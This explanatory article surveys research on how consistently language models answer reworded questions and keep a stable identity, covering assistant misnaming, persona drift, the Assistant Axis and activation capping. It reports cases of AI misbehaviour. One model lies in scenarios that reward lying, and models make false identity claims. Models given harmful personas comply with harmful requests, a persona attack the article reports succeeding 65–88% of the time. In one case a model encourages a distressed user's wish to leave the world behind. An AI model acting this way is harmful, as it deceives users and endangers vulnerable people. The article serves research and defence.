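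There are also clear exceptions. The open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by only one point in accuracy on a reading test, but the larger one answered consistently on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did not test any closed models, so their result may not apply to the most widely used assistants.

Two models can be equally accurate overall but differ in how much their accuracy on a given question depends on its wording. For example, one hypothetical model answers half the questions correctly in every wording and the rest in none, while another has an independent 50% chance of being right on each wording of every question. Both are 50% accurate. With five wordings per question, the first model gets 50% of the questions right at least once and the same 50% right every time. The second gets 97% right at least once but only 3% right every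 time.

Milder versions of this difference are common among real models. In their October study, Faghih and colleagues compared 164 pairs of models whose accuracies were within 3 points of each other. In 24% of the pairs, the more accurate model had fewer questions that it got right in every wording. On a test of writing commands for other software, GPT-5.4-Mini and the small Qwen3 1.7B had nearly the same average accuracy. When a task was worded five ways, GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points more likely to succeed on all five wordings and 6.8 points less likely to succeed on at least one.

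Training or prompting a model to reason can also raise accuracy without improving consistency. When Faghih and colleagues turned on reasoning in six Qwen3 models, the share of arithmetic problems that the models solved in every wording rose. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the share of questions answered correctly in every wording fell by an average of 10.9 points, though accuracy fell by only 3.0. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by 6.2 points, but the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording fell by 4.4.

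Consistency therefore seems to depend mainly on competence. Large gains in accuracy will usually bring large gains in consistency, but small gains may not, so a developer choosing between two similarly accurate models would have to test consistency directly.

### Is a consistent answer more likely to be right?

If a question has one true answer and a model gives two conflicting answers, at least one of them is wrong. Matching answers might suggest that the model is right, but they don't prove it.

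Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested this with a related kind of change. They left the question as it was and put a neutral sentence in front of it. Before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, for example, they added that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They collected 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and scored the model by how little the spread of answers changed:

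$$\text{C3} = 1 - D\bigl(P(Y \mid x),\; P^{\mathcal{E}}(Y \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $P(Y \mid x)$ is the distribution of answers to the plain question $x$, and $P^{\mathcal{E}}(Y \mid x)$ is the distribution when the extra sentences are added to it. $D$ is the distance between the two distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The table compares this score with three other signs that an answer is right, averaged over 16 models. Each number is roughly the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

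| Sign | Arithmetic problems | SimpleQA | Statistics questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states its own confidence | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Answers agree when the question is repeated | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Answers agree across paraphrases | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Answers change little after a neutral sentence | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

Agreement across paraphrases was a much better sign that an answer was correct than the model's own stated confidence, at least for arithmetic and factual questions. It was a slightly worse sign than agreement across repeats of the same wording. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to paraphrases that changed the question's meaning, which would make a model look inconsistent when it had correctly answered a different question.

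They also sorted the questions by accuracy and consistency. On "mastered" questions, the models tended to be right and consistent. On "brittle" questions, the models tended to be right but changed their answers when the context changed. On "biased" questions, the models tended to be wrong in the same way each time, perhaps because they had learned a common misconception. Many of the statistics questions were "biased", which may be why none of the four signs worked well there.

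## Do present-day assistants keep a stable identity?

Most present-day assistants almost always give the right name when asked directly who they are. Some still answer as a different assistant, or as a person, when the question is indirect, is in another language or follows an emotional conversation.

The question "Where do you live?" has a true answer for an assistant, unlike for the Twitter chatbot of 2016, because an assistant is a program that a particular company made. *The Assistant Axis* reports that when Alibaba's Qwen 3 was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it in China.

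### Where the identity comes from

That reply comes mostly from post-training. Developers train a model on conversations in which an assistant answers well, then use reinforcement learning to make highly rated answers more likely. The examples mostly show one character, so they usually give the same answer to a question about the speaker, whereas the Twitter data contained thousands of different answers. Some developers design this character deliberately. Anthropic's *Alignment* web page, which describes one of its research teams, lists developing "the ideal persona" for Claude among the team's aims.

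Developers can also set the identity with a system prompt, text they put before the conversation that users don't normally see. It works like the written profiles of earlier chatbots, and one line is enough to rename most models. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* describes a test in which seven models received a line giving them another assistant's identity. In 29 of 38 combinations of model and identity, the model took on the new name at least 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 said it was Kimi, a Chinese assistant, in all ten runs.

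The models also changed their stated training cutoff to suit the assigned identity, which led them to contradict their other answers. The maker's name was sometimes more stable. In *The Aria Test*, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both accepted that they were called Aria but still named Anthropic and OpenAI as their makers. With extended reasoning turned on, Claude Opus 4.5 refused the name.

GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, also changed its behaviour when its system prompt said it was Claude. It gave uncensored answers to 85% of questions on topics that are politically sensitive in China, compared with 17% without a system prompt. In scenarios that rewarded lying, such as one where a hiring manager wanted only candidates who said they had finished a task, its rate of lying fell from 63–69% to 22%.

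Calling the model GLM, ChatGPT or just a helpful assistant lowered the rate of lying to 20–40%, so the name "Claude" doesn't explain the fall. Even a system prompt containing only the date lowered it to 43%. GLM seems to have been only partly in character when it had no sign that it was working as an assistant.

Present-day assistants also receive far more of the conversation than the Twitter model did, which helps them stick to a name they have already given. In a new chat, the identity has to come from training or the system prompt.

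### Plain questions

The largest test with direct questions is *Who do LLMs self identify as*, which covers 190 models. Each model received eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages and without a system prompt. Each question was sampled five times per language, for a total of 320 answers per model.

About 8% of all answers gave a wrong name. Around 60% of the models gave one at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers, or at most three times. A minority of models therefore produced most of the errors.

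The errors were rarest in English and most common in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a wrong name only in Chinese, while the Qwen2.5 models often did so in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese. Translation is an extreme kind of paraphrase, so these errors are another case of a model changing its answer because the wording changed. Random sampling at a temperature of 0.7 could explain an isolated wrong name among 320 answers, but it does not explain well why errors would appear in only one language.

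Models also differed in how consistent their wrong answers were. When Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude about 95–100% of the time, so they seem to have had one rival identity. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, and those names covered more than a dozen identities, which suggests it had hardly any identity.

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four models that reason before they answer (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) correctly named their own model family in 314 of 320 trials. They gave confused answers in four trials and refused to answer in two. None gave its exact model name, though. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason first, gave much less certain answers about their identity.

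### Indirect questions

Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, made the question harder to recognise by hiding it in stories, puzzles, pictures or unrelated requests. They wrote 12 such prompts and tested each one on 16 models, in ten separate conversations per model. Models that can't process images received only the nine text prompts.

If a model avoided the question, Gemini 3 Flash asked up to three follow-up questions, each more direct than the last. Gemini 3.1 Pro then read the whole conversation and compared the model's claims about itself with the facts. It separated outright false claims, such as naming the wrong company as the model's maker, from claims the model hedged or made while playing a role.

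MiniMax-M2.5 made an outright false claim in 82% of its conversations, Qwen3.5-Plus in 74% and Step-3.5-Flash in 66%. The rates rise to 96%, 92% and 81% when hedged and role-played claims are included. GPT-5.4-Nano, Grok-4.1-fast and Llama 3.3 70B had rates at or near zero.

Two of the models with high rates also appear in *Some models don't identify with their official name*, an earlier survey of 102 models that used plain questions and greetings in English and Chinese.

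| Model | Plain questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 39% | 61% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 27% | 66% |

Both models made more false claims when asked indirectly, but they already had a serious problem with direct questions. The comparison is rough because the survey also counted wrong names in the models' written reasoning, and 64 of its 102 models never gave a wrong name.

The STEMMA rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. Some prompts encourage the model to guess or play a role, and three of the twelve were much more effective than the rest, so another set of prompts might give quite different results. Krishna and Jain collected no human labels for comparison. When they checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand, they found that it didn't consistently separate outright claims from hedged ones, so the rates for both kinds of claim combined are more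 reliable than the rates for outright claims alone. A low rate also doesn't mean that a model named itself correctly, because a model that evaded every question would score 0%.

Newer versions made outright false claims less often. The rate fell from 61% in Kimi K2.5 to 11% in K2.6, and from 74% in Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% in Qwen3.6-Plus. These differences are too large to be chance. Krishna and Jain suspect that the newer versions had more training on their own identity, but did not confirm it. Because each prompt was used in ten conversations, K2.6's remaining 11% could come from just one or two prompts that still elicited false claims.

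### A crowd of assistants

To explain why Kimi would call itself Claude, Krishna and Jain point to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If those outputs include an assistant introducing itself as Claude, the new model learns to produce such introductions. There is some reason to suspect this. *Some models don't identify with their official name* recounts that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts.

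This would be a new form of the mixture of speakers, with assistants in place of Twitter users. The mixture can arise without distillation, because the web now contains a lot of text by assistants and even more about them. Soon after the release of ChatGPT, nearly every model that developers trained as an assistant generated claims that OpenAI had made it, because ChatGPT was the only well-known assistant of this kind.

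An invented example shows why post-training might fix this in one language but not another. Suppose that before post-training, a model is four times as likely to give a rival's name as its own in English, and 40 times as likely in Chinese. Post-training then multiplies the odds of its own name by 100 in both languages, to 25 to 1 in English and 2.5 to 1 in Chinese. With sampling, the model now gives its own name 96% of the time in English but only 71% in Chinese. Greedy decoding would hide this difference, because the model's own name is now more likely than the rival's in both languages.

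The evidence for distillation is mixed. When Kimi misnames itself, it tends to give one particular name, which fits distillation well. But Claude models sometimes say they are Qwen or DeepSeek, and it seems unlikely that Anthropic trained them on those models' outputs. A reader of *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* also points out that a developer could replace the name "Claude" in the training data. Krishna and Jain call their results correlational.

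If Kimi had absorbed Claude's character along with its name, it should write like Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* tested this on a later version, Kimi K3. In scenarios that tempted models to lie, Claude Sonnet 4.6 began 88% of its replies with a phrase such as "I want to be direct with you". Kimi K3 did so in 11%, whether or not the prompt told it that it was Claude. GLM's rate rose from 12% to 42% when given Claude's name, but it also began to overuse "I appreciate", which Claude hardly ever wrote in this test. So GLM can roughly imitate Claude, but Kimi K3 seems to have picked up little more than the name.

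Kimi K3 did not even give its own name consistently. On 17 July, it called itself Claude in four of ten runs. Another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, found that most such claims came from a single phrasing of the question. Three days later, the model gave the right name every time and never claimed to be Claude in 40 further answers. The developer had probably changed something on its servers, possibly without retraining the model.

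### A choice that nobody wrote down

An assistant's name and maker are in its training data and often in its prompt. Many other facts about a character are in neither, so the model has to invent them. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can make a choice and keep to it without writing it down.

The researchers used a version of the game 20 questions. One model received a list of ten numbers, or of ten things such as animals, and had to choose one in secret. Another model asked yes-or-no questions to find out which. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation, asked in the copy for the chosen item's position on the list, and recorded the reply. The game then continued in the original conversation, without this extra question. They set the temperature to zero so that sampling could not explain any changes,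 although some of the reasoning models did not allow that setting.

The table shows how often the choice changed, as a share of the turns in a game.

| Model | Numbers | Things |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| Seed-1.6, with reasoning | 29% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 54% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 71% | 33% |

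Luo and colleagues summarise their results as models changing their choice in about 17% to over 50% of turns, though the full results run from 11% to 100%. The choice changed at least once in nearly every game. The 100% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is odd, because a model picking one of ten numbers at random each turn would change its choice only 90% of the time. The figure is probably due to how the model answered the extra question.

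Often, nothing in the conversation showed that a model had changed its choice. GPT-4o, for example, changed its choice in every game, but an automatic judge found no contradictions among its answers.

The word "changed" may be misleading, because the model may never have chosen a number. A language model calculates each reply from the text so far. When it writes that it has picked a number, its internal activity could encode a particular number for later replies to use, but it doesn't have to. The extra question doesn't measure that activity, since the model has to answer with a position on the list whether or not it had already encoded a number. Shanahan and colleagues used the same game to make this point about chatbots in general.

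Suppose a model has three candidates left, with probabilities of 0.40 for 20, 0.35 for 60 and 0.25 for 80. If the researchers ask for its choice, greedy decoding gives 20. The other player then asks whether the number is above 50. The most likely answer is yes, because 60 and 80 have a combined probability of 0.60. That rules out 20, so the next time the researchers ask, the model chooses 60. Its visible answers are consistent, and it hasn't forgotten anything, because it only ever had a set of probabilities. The Twitter model could have produced Los Angeles and England in the same way.

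Luo and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. Penalising the model for moving away from its first set of probabilities cut changes from 37% of turns to 14%, but it still contradicted itself openly in every game. Training it on answers to the extra question instead cut the share of games with an open contradiction from 100% to 14%, while changes fell only to 32%. These percentages are consistent with samples of just 21 games, so they are rough, but keeping a hidden choice and avoiding visible contradictions appear to be separate skills.

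The simpler remedy is to write the choice into the input, since the models had trouble only when it was missing. For a chatbot with a persona, Kang and colleagues recommend adding each invented fact to the profile. Until a birthplace is added, for example, the character may not have a fixed one.

### Finding the assistant inside the network

A model can also stop acting as the assistant altogether. *The Assistant Axis* describes a way to measure this from a model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network calculates for every word. The researchers studied three models with public weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

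The researchers used 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. Each role had five system prompts and the same 240 questions, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A language model checked the answers, and the researchers discarded those that were not in character. They averaged the activations over all the words of the remaining answers to get one vector per role. They did the same for the model's ordinary assistant character, using neutral system prompts or none.

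The Assistant Axis is the difference between the assistant's vector and the average of the role vectors:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} \bar{h}_r$$

In a toy version with two numbers per vector, the assistant might be at $(4, 1)$, a pirate at $(0, 3)$ and a poet at $(2, -1)$. The two roles average $(1, 1)$, and subtracting that from the assistant's vector gives the axis, $(3, 0)$. The first number therefore measures how assistant-like the model is. The second number distinguishes the pirate from the poet but doesn't affect position along the axis. A reply with activations of $(2, 5)$ would lie a third of the way along the axis from the average role to the assistant.

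The Assistant Axis was close to the direction along which the role vectors varied most, which the researchers calculated without using the assistant's vector. In all three models, that direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to ones such as reviewers and consultants, with the assistant near the reviewers and consultants. At the middle layer, that direction's cosine similarity to the Assistant Axis was above 0.71.

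To test whether the direction affects behaviour, the researchers added or subtracted multiples of it while the model was writing. When they pushed Qwen away from the assistant end, it answered the question to the economist by saying it was born in São Paulo. In the role of a debugger, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than ten years of experience. Llama took on other identities even more readily, and these were human about as often as nonhuman. The network can evidently still speak as many different people, and shifting its activations is enough to produce an answer like those of the Twitter model.

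The direction seems to exist before post-training, because Gemma's base model, which has had none, had nearly the same main directions. When the researchers pushed base models towards the assistant end and had them complete a sentence about their job, the models more often described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant. These results support Marks and colleagues' view that post-training selects and refines a character the model has already learned.

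### What moves a model along the axis

The researchers then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This pattern held for all three models, whichever model played the user.

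*The Assistant Axis* calls a model's movement away from its assistant persona "persona drift". The model's position on the axis seems to depend more on the latest user message than on a gradual slide. That message alone explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model at the assistant end. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience led to replies further away.

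A model that has drifted away from the assistant persona can also return to it. In one conversation, Qwen agreed to play a broker who dealt in illegal share tips. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the assistant's usual range, and it then refused to help with a fake passport about half the time. The model seems to infer anew from the conversation which character to play, much as older chatbots inferred which speaker was answering.

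Leaving the assistant character raises the risk of harmful behavior but isn't always harmful, since the angel role was about as far from the assistant as the demon role. The researchers gave Qwen and the other models a role in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. In a simulated conversation with an emotionally distressed user, Llama eventually encouraged the user's wish to leave the world behind.

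### Keeping the model in range

The remedy in *The Assistant Axis*, activation capping, sets a lower limit $\tau$ on how assistant-like the activations may be. If $h$ is the list of activations and $v$ is the axis, scaled to a length of 1, the program replaces $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how far $h$ extends along the axis. In the toy example, $v$ becomes $(1, 0)$. With a limit of 3.5, a reply at $(2, 5)$ falls short by 1.5, so the program moves it to $(3.5, 5)$. The second number doesn't change. A reply at $(4, 5)$ is already above the limit, and the program leaves it alone.

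The researchers set the limit at the 25th percentile of the values they collected from the assistant and the roles, which is about where the average assistant reply falls. They had to apply it to more than one layer, and the best settings covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later part of the network.

They tested capping on 1,100 prompts that assign the model a harmful persona and then make a harmful request. Capping reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, arithmetic and emotional intelligence. Without capping, such prompts had succeeded 65–88% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave a harmful reply 26–35% of the time.

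These results come from three models that were well behind the leaders and did not reason before answering, and the users in the long conversations were simulated. More importantly for consistency, the researchers measured harmful replies and did not check whether capping makes a model give the same answer to reworded questions about itself. Capping should help prevent a model from suddenly claiming it was born in São Paulo, but it probably wouldn't stop Kimi from calling itself Claude, because Claude is also an assistant, so both names would fit the same end of the axis.

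### Activation directions and speaker embeddings

Steering a model along the axis adds the same multiple of $v$ to its activations at every word, much as the Speaker Model of 2016 added the same $W_v v_i$ to the inputs of its gates. Either method might make the answers more consistent, because the added vector doesn't depend on how the user phrases the question.

A speaker embedding is an input that the network learned to use during training, and the Speaker Model needed one for every reply. Researchers find an activation direction after training, by comparing the network's activations in different roles. The network works normally without any intervention, so they can also use the direction to measure the model's persona without changing it. A speaker embedding can't measure this, because it specifies who the model should be and stays the same even when the reply sounds like someone else.

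A speaker embedding can also specify more than the Assistant Axis can. Its 1,000 numbers could at least hint at a speaker's country or age. The Assistant Axis is a single scale that runs from the assistant to everyone else, so it can set whether a model answers as an assistant, which has no home, but not where any other speaker lives.

Persona vectors, which Chen and others introduced in 2025 and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, offer finer control over individual traits. The method starts with a plain-language description of a trait, such as a tendency to flatter. It then takes the model's average activations when the model shows the trait and subtracts the average when it doesn't. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Developers can also use the vector to detect unwanted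 changes in character after further training.

A later group made ten persona vectors, one for each end of the Big Five personality scales, and combined them to set several traits at once. Xing and Fernández had pursued the same aim in 2018 with personality scores, but they had to train their network to use them. Like those scores, persona vectors describe a speaker's manner but include no facts about the speaker's life.

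Tools that work on activations would matter less if post-training reliably produced the same character in every context. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic increasingly needs to look inside its models, both to catch unwanted behaviour as it happens and to anticipate how training will shape later models. The tests of identity suggest that such checks are useful partly because training may not carry over from one context to another. A model that has learned to answer "Who are you?" in English may not have learned what to say when asked the same question in Chinese or inside a detective story.
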